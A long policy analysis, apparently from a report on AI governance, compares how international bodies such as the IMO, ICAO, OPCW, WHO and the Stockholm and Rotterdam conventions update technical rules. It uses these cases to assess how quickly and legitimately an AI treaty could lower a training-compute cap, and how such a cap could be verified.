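The 1974 convention uses tacit acceptance. For example, when the Maritime Safety Committee changed the code for life-saving equipment, it gave governments until 1 July 2015 to object. The change would enter into force on 1 January 2016 unless enough of them objected (UK Government, 2020).

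The procedure has also worked after a disaster. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Thirteen months later, in April 1988, the Maritime Safety Committee adopted an amendment requiring indicators on the bridge that show whether such doors are closed. It entered into force on 22 October 1989, 18 months after its adoption and about two years and seven months after the disaster.

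IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time for amendments under tacit acceptance, but some take much longer. i-law lists changes to SOLAS from May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 that all entered into force on 1 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the earliest of them. A common date lets shipowners and inspectors prepare for several changes at once, but it gives up much of the speed that tacit acceptance makes possible.

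Unless it provides otherwise, a binding amendment on the structure of ships applies only to ships whose construction begins on or after the date the amendment enters into force, according to the text in i-law. An older ship can therefore sail for decades without meeting the new standard. A similar exemption for AI training runs already in progress would matter less, since most runs end within months, but it would still let a developer begin a large run shortly before a lower cap took effect.

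### The dispute over shipping emissions

Tacit acceptance has been less useful where governments strongly disagree. The IMO Net-Zero Framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. Governments approved a draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL amendments normally enter into force by tacit acceptance at least 16 months after adoption, so the framework could have become binding in late 2027.

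Bloomberg (2025) reported that the United States proposed explicit acceptance instead at the October meeting. Governments would then have had to opt in after the vote. The draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. The shipping association BIMCO warned in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that some requirements might have become retroactive by the time the framework entered into force, if it did at all.

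Governments adjourned the meeting on the IMO Net-Zero Framework for a year without voting on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia proposed the adjournment, and 57 states voted in favour and 49 against, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. A simple majority of those voting was enough to prevent the rule's adoption, so opponents did not need to persuade a third of the parties to object to it after adoption.

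The United States continued to object in 2026, calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" in a formal submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission*. A working group with nearly 1,400 registered participants then negotiated for five days in November without settling the main differences. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reported that governments would not vote that year. If they adopted the framework in January 2027, it could not enter into force before May 2028, just over three years after they approved the draft.

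The opponents at the end of 2026 included Panama, Liberia, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, according to an observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). Panama and Liberia register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Parties with half of the world's tonnage can block an adopted amendment by objecting, so the two countries' position could matter even after adoption.

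The dispute also delayed an unrelated rule, which creates a zone in the north-east Atlantic where ships must use fuel with no more than 0.10 per cent sulphur. Governments were supposed to adopt it at the October meeting. BIMCO considered the rule fairly uncontroversial, but it was in the same package as the framework. Governments adopted it separately about six months later. The zone will enter into force on 1 September 2027 and the limits will apply a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

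A change to how inspectors count FLOP might pass as easily as the Atlantic zone did once it was considered separately. A lower cap that stopped leading companies from training their next models would more likely cause a dispute like the one over the Net-Zero Framework. An AI treaty could at least keep such decisions in separate packages, so that a dispute over the cap did not delay a correction to the counting method.

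### Aviation standards and national differences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on matters such as pilots' licences, navigation equipment and airport design. ICAO says that going from the first proposal to adoption typically takes about two years, although an urgent proposal can move faster.

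ICAO's member states elect a 36-member council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, or 24 members. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide to the procedure, if the council adopts a standard in March, the other states usually have about four months to register their disapproval. The standard becomes effective in July unless more than half of ICAO's members, or 97 of 193, disapprove, which the guide says has never happened. States are then supposed to apply the standard from November, about eight months after its adoption and 32 months after the first proposal.

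A state can still depart from a standard without persuading others to oppose it. EU legislation reproduced by EU Monitor describes ICAO standards as binding within the limits of the Chicago Convention, the agency's founding treaty. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, can notify ICAO of the difference. A new standard can therefore take effect internationally while some countries keep older rules. The notices are meant to show airlines and other governments where those older rules apply.

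ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a working paper for its 2013 assembly, called the notification and publication of differences "far from satisfactory". The number of differences had risen so much that the secretariat could not translate and publish them promptly. In some cases, publication came 8 to 45 months after an amendment became applicable, with an average of 22 months. Pilots and airlines could therefore be using an incomplete list of differences nearly two years after a rule had changed.

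The paper reported that states often struggled to review each amendment, change their own rules and send the required notices on time, partly because the rules changed so frequently. Many states also lacked trained staff or a procedure for identifying differences between their rules and ICAO's standards. ICAO therefore proposed keeping the limit of one amendment a year for each annex and setting more realistic dates for applying new standards. A later ICAO assembly paper included another request for the council to examine why states had trouble applying new standards on time.

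An AI treaty that changed its cap every few weeks could have the same problem, particularly in countries with small regulators. But a late notice would be more serious, because developers could move their training runs to a country that still had the higher cap. Monitored data centres would help because officials there could apply a new cap without waiting for a notice from each government.

### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons list

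The Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure for technical changes has fixed deadlines. Under Article XV, a state sends a proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The executive council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object, and the change is approved if none does. It normally binds all parties 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. An uncontested change can take effect in about a year.

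In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. No Novichok was on the convention's lists at the time. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of these agents in October 2018, and the executive council recommended the change in January 2019.

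The proposal did not pass by silence, so the conference of the parties had to decide. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions. On 27 November 2019 the conference approved both proposals by consensus, and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020. These were the first additions to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997.

The process took 27 months from the attack and about 20 months from the proposal. If nobody had objected to the council's recommendation, the change could have become binding around October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. An objection can therefore delay a change, but the objecting state cannot veto it, because the conference can approve a disputed proposal by a two-thirds vote. It did not need such a vote in this case.

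The danger from this delay was limited because the convention already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was listed. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and accept inspections. A treaty that caps training compute has no such general prohibition unless negotiators include one. If a new training method made a dangerous model possible with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer could legally train that model under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP until someone lowered the cap. A general ban on training superintelligence by any method would reduce this risk, but inspectors would find it harder to apply than a numerical cap.

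### Emergency recommendations on health

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure for cases that can't wait even a few months. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, and then issues temporary recommendations to governments, for example on border checks, vaccination or the treatment of travellers. These recommendations lapse after three months but can be extended for up to three months at a time.

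WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided on whether the outbreak met the test for an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day, one month after the first report.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, criticised the response in 2021. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020. It also found that the regulations restrained rapid action more than they assisted it, and that too many governments waited to see how the virus spread even after the declaration. WHO did not recommend restrictions on travel or trade that January, but many countries ignored this advice and soon imposed them.

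WHO could act within a month partly because its recommendations do not bind anyone. The 30-day emergency change in MIRI's drafts would have legal force, so WHO's experience is only limited evidence that governments would accept it. The health regulations expressly allow renewal, which MIRI's drafts leave open, and WHO continued to issue temporary recommendations on COVID-19 until May 2023. If an AI treaty allowed renewal on the same terms, a temporary cap could also last for years, and the drafters would have to decide how many extensions an official could grant without the council's approval.

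### The times compared

Each interval in the table starts at the earliest clear date, which is sometimes the date of a disaster and sometimes that of a formal proposal, so the intervals are not strictly comparable. The table also includes the FATF's response to the September 2001 attacks and an ordinary adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

| Change | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency advice on COVID-19 (not binding) | First report, December 2019 | Declaration, January 2020 | 1 month |
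| FATF rules on terrorist financing (not legally binding) | Attacks, September 2001 | Adoption, October 2001 | At most 7 weeks |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Circulation of proposal | Entry into force | About 14 months |
| Novichok agents | Attack, March 2018 | Entry into force, June 2020 | 27 months |
| Bow-door indicators on ferries | Accident, March 1987 | Entry into force, October 1989 | 31 months |
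| Typical aviation standard | First proposal | Date states should apply it | About 32 months |
| First amendment to the 1960 SOLAS convention | Adoption, 1966 | Entry into force in a new convention, May 1980 | About 14 years |
| Net-Zero Framework | Approval of draft, April 2025 | Still not adopted in December 2026 | More than 19 months |

Most of the binding changes that did not require ratification took one to three years. The 14 months for a Montreal adjustment do not include the time experts and governments need to prepare a proposal. Listing a new persistent pollutant can take several years because experts must review it first. The two responses made within weeks came from bodies whose decisions had no direct legal force, and both followed events that had made most governments willing to act.

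Governments could change technical rules faster if they wanted to. Much of the delay after adoption is deliberate, because shipowners need time to install equipment and parliaments may need to pass laws. A developer needs no new equipment to stop a training run, so a lower compute cap could take effect within days of a vote. Governments would find it harder to shorten the time they need to recognise a danger and agree on a response.

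### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Whether a two-year delay is acceptable depends on how quickly training methods improve. If they become g times as efficient each year, a developer needs 1/g as much computation after one year to reach the same level of ability, or a third as much if g is 3. After t years, a fixed threshold permits gᵗ times as much effective computation, meaning the computation the original methods would have needed to reach the same ability.

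MIRI uses a 2024 estimate that g is about 3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gave a central estimate of 6 in December 2025, with a range from 1 to 50. The table shows how much effective computation the same threshold would permit after different delays.

| Time since the threshold was right | Effective computation if g = 3 | Effective computation if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
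| 14 months | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| 27 months | 12 times | 56 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and its parties take 27 months to lower the cap, as long as it took to list the Novichok agents. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, developers could by the end of that delay train models that would once have needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If g is 6, the figure is 5.6 × 10²⁵. With a delay of 30 days, the cap would in effect loosen by only 10 or 20 per cent.

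Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their proposed cap. A developer could build an equally capable model under the cap after about 15 months if g is 3, or about nine months if g is 6. Many of the bodies in the first table would not have completed a rule change by then.

These figures depend on g, and estimates of g are very uncertain. If g is 1, training methods are not improving and the threshold permits the same amount of effective computation indefinitely. If g is 50, it permits more than 6,000 times as much after 27 months. The formula also assumes steady progress, so it is a poor guide to how much time a treaty body would have after a jump like the transformer.

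*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes convening an expert panel regularly and letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. Like MIRI's technical body, the regulators would use tests of models' abilities to decide when to lower the threshold. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. Testing also takes time. If officials needed six months to discover an improvement, the threshold would already permit 1.7 times as much effective computation when g is 3, even if the council approved the new number the day they discovered it.

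Negotiators could instead agree on a schedule in advance, like the Montreal Protocol's schedule for hydrofluorocarbons. For example, the cap might fall by two thirds every year unless the council voted to suspend the reduction. That schedule would avoid most of the delay if g were close to 3. If g were 6, the permitted effective computation would still double every year, and if progress had almost stopped, the cap would become needlessly strict. A schedule would therefore still need a procedure for corrections, though they could be smaller and less frequent.

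A treaty could also slow the ageing itself by restricting research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues would enforce such restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The cap on large training runs would also prevent developers from testing new methods at full scale. If these measures reduced g from 3 to 1.2, a threshold would permit 1.5 times as much effective computation after 27 months, instead of 12 times. A treaty body as slow as the OPCW might then be able to update the threshold quickly enough.

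Without restrictions on research, a cap could instead raise g, because developers who could no longer gain an advantage by using more chips would have a stronger reason to use the permitted computation better. AI systems that helped with the research could raise g further. But a ban on research is harder to check than a limit on training, because many experiments need only a few chips and a new idea needs none. The faster the technical body can change the cap, the less the treaty has to rely on a research ban that inspectors may be unable to enforce.

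## Who supplies the expertise, and how independent it is

A treaty body can lower a threshold in time only if its experts notice that it is outdated and governments believe them. Treaties handle this differently. The Stockholm Convention has a committee that applies written criteria. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a board that studies any science that may affect the treaty. The rules on seabed mining make it hard for governments to reject the experts' advice.

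### Written criteria for persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment. Like the ozone panels, its Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee can only make recommendations. Governments nominate its 31 experts by region, and the conference of the parties appoints them. The secretariat publishes the new members' CVs, and members review conflicts of interest in a closed session before the committee meets, according to the agenda for its 2024 meeting.

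The committee examines a chemical in three stages, each with criteria in its own annex. In the screening, it checks whether the chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and causes harm. It then writes a risk profile to determine whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough damage to justify global action. It considers what a ban would cost only in the third stage, risk management, when it also recommends how to control the chemical. A government therefore cannot argue in the screening that a ban would cost too much. The committee can also outvote a member, as it did at all three stages for the pesticide endosulfan.

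Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm children's brain development, recently went through the whole procedure. The European Union proposed the listing in 2021, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, and Indian pesticide manufacturers led the opposition with their government's support. The later dates come mainly from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) and the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

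| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Chlorpyrifos passes the committee's screening |
| September 2022 | The committee postpones the risk profile because some members question how severe the harm is |
| October 2023 | The committee adopts the risk profile |
| September 2024 | The committee recommends a ban with exemptions for seven uses |
| May 2025 | The conference adopts a ban with exemptions for 22 uses |
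| December 2025 | The UN notifies the parties |
| December 2026 | The ban takes effect for parties that have not opted out |

The final date follows from the UN's notification of 16 December 2025, which gives parties a year to opt out. COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention* lists the date as 9 October 2026 instead.

The exemptions caused most of the dispute. At the September 2024 meeting, several members opposed any exemptions, saying that farmers had alternatives for every use. An observer from China replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, insisted that exemptions needed a scientific basis and cited papers from China as an example of suitable evidence. Kenya's member, John Mumbo, asked how experts from countries with little capacity were supposed to provide such papers.

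The committee's list of seven uses included rice, citrus and peanuts, the three crops for which China had wanted exemptions. It left out cotton, which Cameroon's member considered important to his country, and maize, which Sierra Leone's member had requested. He said he represented 52 countries and was still waiting for details from his ministry. A smaller group of members had found that farmers had affordable alternatives for both crops. The decision may well have been right, but the written criteria favoured governments that could prepare evidence. The exchange also shows that members nominated by governments do not always act as independent scientists.

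At the conference in May 2025, governments added both crops. The final list covers 18 crops, the control of leaf-cutting ants, locusts and cattle ticks, and the treatment of timber in building foundations. Supporters of the additions cited food security and the lack of alternatives proven under their own conditions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) objected that the parties had tripled the exempted uses without any review by the committee. The number of exempted uses does not show how much more chlorpyrifos farmers will use, and a country must register to use an exemption. The exemptions last five years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025).

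The same conference reopened its 2023 ban on UV-328, a plastic additive, because Ethiopia asked for an exemption for aircraft parts. It then urged parties not to use amendments this way again.

Governments have still accepted the committee's main conclusions. By September 2024, the conference had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals also has an expert committee with written criteria, but its conference needs consensus to list a chemical, so a few governments can block a listing even when the parties agree that the chemical meets the criteria. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos did, but six of them still opposed listing it in 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, and the conference postponed the decision again.

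### A standing board for chemical weapons

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a much broader task. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* traces the board to a 1987 French proposal. France argued that new science could undermine the future treaty's verification system, and the idea was vague enough that other governments had little reason to object. Negotiators later made the text more detailed but deliberately left some of it vague, because they disagreed about how to divide responsibility for the board between the director-general and the member states.

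The convention made the director-general responsible for organising the board, but the disagreement continued. A preparatory commission worked from 1993 to 1997 without producing terms of reference for the board. The parties adopted them in December 1997, and the board held its first session in September 1998, eleven years after France's proposal. The OPCW's budget covered one meeting a year, and the board could hold others only if they cost the organisation nothing.

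In 2018 the board recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI, and in 2023 it called for close monitoring. The director-general announced a temporary working group in July 2024, which worked throughout 2025 and published OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. The group's 15 members came from 14 states and included board members, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities, and China hosted one of its three main meetings. Outside funding can give donors some influence over which subjects the board studies, even if they have no say in its conclusions.

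The group found that AI tools can help chemists plan how to make a substance and predict how toxic it will be. The same tools could reduce the time and skill needed to design a chemical weapon. Automated laboratories that customers operate remotely add to the danger because they could change the signs inspectors look for.

Some of the group's 16 recommendations concern misuse. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that require no identity check. It also wants the OPCW to develop a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of questions on these platforms.

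Other recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. The group wants an AI system to extract data from states' declarations, with experts checking every record. It also recommends testing AI models that identify chemicals from sensor data, simulating chemical plants to train inspectors, and pairing states that have advanced AI skills with states that do not.

The group did not recommend that the parties change the convention's lists of chemicals. Most of its recommendations are addressed to the secretariat, so the director-general could start on some without a vote, though governments must approve the money for new staff and computer systems. The board can study a danger long before anyone proposes a rule, but its reports don't oblige anyone to propose one. The group's report appeared 20 months after the director-general announced the group, and it concluded that no single assessment could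 remain sufficient because AI changes so quickly.

### Experts who shape mining permits

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its Legal and Technical Commission drafts rules and environmental guidance and reviews companies' applications to explore or mine. Governments nominate the commission's members, and the Authority's 36-member council elects them for five years. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, commission members may not have a financial interest in seabed mining.

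When the commission recommends approving an application, the council must accept it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it. Under a 1994 agreement, the two thirds must include a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of these groups, including the largest investors in seabed mining, have only four members each. If all four members of such a group vote, two of them can save an application that the other 34 council members oppose. If the council makes no decision, the application normally counts as approved after 60 days.

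Nauru Ocean Resources, a company sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, applied for an exploration area in 2008. The following year it asked the Authority to postpone the application because Nauru wanted to know how far a small state would be liable for damage caused by a company it sponsored. An international tribunal answered that question in February 2011. That July the commission recommended approval, and the council agreed within days.

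Researchers and environmental groups have long criticised the commission for meeting mostly behind closed doors. Outsiders, including governments without a member on the commission, cannot easily tell how it weighed the evidence for a recommendation that the council will find very hard to reject. The Authority responds that members handle companies' confidential data and that the chair reports to the council after each session. Under its rules, the commission must also consider holding open meetings on matters of general interest that involve no confidential information. Secrecy is much harder to justify for environmental standards than for the location of valuable minerals.

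Parties to an AI treaty would face similar decisions about exemptions for training runs above the cap. If the treaty copied the seabed rule, a panel that misjudged a model could let a dangerous run go ahead against the wishes of most governments. The treaty could instead require both the panel's support and a vote of the council before such a run.

### The vote on cannabis

Under the 1961 UN drug convention, WHO recommends how strictly states should control a substance, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Cannabis was on two of the convention's lists. Schedule I requires strict controls but allows medical use. Schedule IV is for especially dangerous substances with little medical value, such as heroin.

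WHO's expert committee on drug dependence reviewed the evidence on cannabis in 2018 and concluded that it was less dangerous than most substances in Schedule IV and had some medical uses. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV while keeping it in Schedule I, and made five other recommendations on related substances. Governments twice postponed the vote on these recommendations.

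On 2 December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one supporter had voted against, the proposal would have failed. The Commission adopted none of the World Health Organization's other five recommendations. One of them would have clarified that preparations consisting mainly of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound, were outside international control.

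Governments accepted the recommendation that changed least in practice, since it left cannabis under the strict controls of Schedule I. Many were unwilling to do anything that might look like legalisation, although the experts were no less certain of their last recommendation than of their first. Governments can also ignore advice without voting on it, as they did with a catch formula that whaling scientists had developed.

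| Experts | Who chooses them | What happens to their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm review committee | Governments nominate, the conference appoints | The conference decides and can add exemptions |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | The director-general, after consulting states | Nobody has to vote on it |
| Seabed commission | Governments nominate, the council elects | Approval stands unless the council rejects it by a special majority |
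| WHO drug committee | WHO's director-general | WHO makes a recommendation, which governments accept or reject by majority |

### Recruiting experts for an AI body

A body that sets compute thresholds would have more trouble finding independent experts than any of these bodies. A few companies hold the most capable models, much of the knowledge about how to train them, and most of the test results. They also pay far more than international organisations do. The OPCW's working group called AI expertise critical and recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, although the OPCW only needs them to support its work on chemicals. An AI treaty body would need such people for its main task.

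AI companies are the obvious source of expertise, but relying on them creates conflicts of interest. Many of their researchers own shares in their employer. A lower cap could hurt a company planning a larger training run, but it could help one that already had a model above the cap by keeping out new competitors. An expert with shares might therefore favour a cap that was too high or too low, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

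A ban on financial interests, like the one for seabed experts, would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates unless they sold their shares. The OPCW's group included people from industry, but only for a year and only to give advice. An AI body could partly solve the problem by consulting company researchers in the same way and applying stricter rules to the permanent staff who propose thresholds, including a waiting period before they could work for a developer. These rules would make recruitment harder still, so governments would have to pay these staff more than usual.

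Governments would also have to help poorer countries take part. Mumbo's objection about pesticides would apply even more strongly to AI, because a country without large data centres cannot easily repeat a company's tests. If only American, Chinese and European experts could produce evidence, the treaty's neutrally worded criteria would in practice favour those countries.

### Checking models without taking them

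The technical body's staff may not need to see everything a company knows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes six ways of checking large-scale AI work while protecting models, data and code from theft. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

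| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show if the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
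| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Network taps record the traffic between its chips. A small cluster that both sides have secured then repeats parts of the run to check that the declared code and data produced the model. Power readings help show whether the data centre also did undeclared work. Once inspectors know they have the right model, they can have it tested and receive the results without taking a copy.

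This would make the body depend less on people who know a company's training methods and more on specialists in hardware and computer security. Both sides would have to examine the monitoring devices, since either might suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness, and a country without such specialists would have to trust someone else's.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in these checks, but that cheats could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology. But they would need safeguards against abuse, since a government that can question every AI researcher could use that power for other purposes.

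To set the computation limit, the body would need experts who can interpret tests of what models can do, even if verification were perfect. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that a model used less computation than the limit without showing that the limit prevents the danger.

### Criteria and secrecy for compute thresholds

An AI treaty could adapt the Stockholm committee's three stages. At the screening stage, experts would check whether a new training method had reduced the computation needed for a given ability by, say, half. In the risk profile, they would establish whether models below the cap could now do something dangerous. In the last stage, they would consider what a lower cap would cost and whether to allow exemptions. A government that opposed the change would have to dispute particular results rather than simply call the experts alarmist.

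The stages would have to be much faster than they were for chlorpyrifos, which took 19 months to get from the risk profile to the conference's decision. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed threshold would permit 5.7 times as much effective computation after such a delay. The treaty could instead lower the cap temporarily as soon as the experts adopted the risk profile, and let governments argue about exemptions afterwards.

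Written criteria also need reliable measurements. Laboratories have established methods for measuring how long a chemical persists, but an AI model may do badly on a test because the testers did not know how to bring out its abilities. A developer that knows the criteria could also train a model to score just below them. The technical body would therefore have to keep some of its tests secret and revise them regularly.

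Other evidence would be too dangerous to publish. The OPCW's working group recommended using AI to look for new ways to make known chemical weapons, including from chemicals no treaty controls. The secretariat could hardly publish a successful result. An AI body would have the same problem with some of its model tests.

The criticism of the seabed commission is a reason to limit such secrecy. An AI body could publish its criteria, the experts' names and financial interests, and how they voted, while withholding the dangerous details. It could also let a few experts nominated by other governments examine the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality. MIRI's coalition draft guarantees such access only to the United States and China.

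## Whether states accept rules they did not vote for

A government that loses a vote on a compute threshold still has to stop its own companies from training models above it. It is more likely to do so if it accepts that the treaty body had the right to decide. Scholars call this right legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes a normative sense, in which an institution has the right to rule, from a sociological sense, in which people widely believe that it does.

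Legitimacy matters most when a state dislikes a particular rule. A state that regards a treaty body as legitimate has some reason to apply a threshold it considers too strict, just as someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has a reason to follow even those that seem pointless. Without such a reason, each government would apply only the thresholds it agreed with, and there would be little point in voting on them.

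### Where the right to decide comes from

International law has traditionally relied on consent, so a treaty binds only the states that accept it. In *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, Bodansky (1999) warned that legitimacy would become a central issue in environmental law as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies, because people saw the international process as insufficiently democratic. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) described a whole literature on the gap between these institutions' power and the justification for it.

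A state that joins a treaty with majority voting consents only to the procedure. Suppose a parliament ratifies an AI treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten years later the other parties vote to lower the cap to 10²². The parliament never considered the lower cap, and most of its members may have changed since ratification.

Guzman (2011) replies in *Against Consent* that international lawyers value consent too highly. If every state must agree to a change, any state that benefits from the present rules can block it or demand concessions for accepting it, and the people harmed by the resulting delay have not consented to it either.

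*COPing with Consent* (2002), by the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée, examines conferences of the parties. States at these conferences usually argue over drafts for years, with scientists and campaigners present, and meet the same governments again the next year, rather than voting once on a finished rule. Brunnée thought formal consent still mattered, but that this shared process did much to make states treat the results as binding. *Collective decision making in international governance* goes further and describes such conferences as essentially international legislatures. In *The New International Law Makers*, Wiersema (2009) pointed to conference decisions that take effect without every party's consent and don't let dissenters opt out.

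Under MIRI's book draft, the council can vote on a new threshold after 24 hours, so most governments would have no part in the discussion. A decision made that quickly cannot be justified by pointing to a process that takes years. Even a long negotiation mainly persuades the delegates who attend it, and their parliaments and courts may not be persuaded.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an international body legitimate. Requiring every state's consent would also let a tyranny deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it is not enough. A weak democracy may have little choice but to join a body such as the World Trade Organization, officials make many decisions that voters never see, and people in undemocratic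 countries have no say. A worldwide democracy could overcome these objections in theory, but Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of one.

One proposed standard for judging institutions falls between consent and democracy. An institution must not persist in serious injustices, must provide benefits that the alternatives would not, and must keep to its own procedures and goals. It should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It must also give outsiders enough information to question its decisions and even its aims. An AI body that kept nearly all its model tests secret would have trouble meeting the last condition.

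Their standard is hard to apply to AI because the states whose consent carries the most moral weight are not always the ones whose cooperation is most needed. By this standard, China's refusal would do little to make a compute cap illegitimate, but it could make the cap useless. Governments may also disagree about whether the institution is beneficial. A state that considers superintelligence a remote danger will see little benefit in a cap, even one adopted through a good procedure.

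Nico Krisch argued in *The Decay of Consent* (2014) that when treaties that need consent cannot deal with global problems, governments turn to less formal bodies, which often give a few powerful states more control than a treaty would. The FATF fits this description.

Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, reply that weak states had little real choice under the older system. Powerful states could exploit the many separate treaty regimes, which reduced other states' consent to a formality. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to accepting the terms of an operating system upgrade. If Benvenisti and Downs are right, a small country could gain influence by trading its veto for an equal vote in a body that decides by majority.

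### The asbestos deadlock

The Rotterdam Convention still lets any member country veto additions to its list of chemicals, and a few governments have used that veto for nearly two decades to keep chrysotile (white asbestos) off the list. Listing a chemical requires exporters to comply with each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but does not ban it. Chrysotile causes cancer, but builders in many countries still use it in roofing and pipes.

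In 2006 Canada, Russia, India and several others objected to the expert committee's recommendation to list chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. The table shows some of the states that blocked later attempts. It draws on Insurance Journal (2011), *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed* by the trade union federation IndustriALL, and *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen (2023).

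| Meeting | States that opposed listing |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan |

Several of these countries mined or traded asbestos. Canada, once a leading exporter, was no longer among the named opponents in 2017, but other countries still blocked the listing of chrysotile. Arthur Frank of Drexel University called the 2017 result "the tyranny of the minority", as quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

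At the latest meeting, in May 2025, six of the 167 parties again blocked the listing of chrysotile. The conference will return to chrysotile at its next meeting, provisionally scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). By then, more than 20 years will have passed since the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria for listing.

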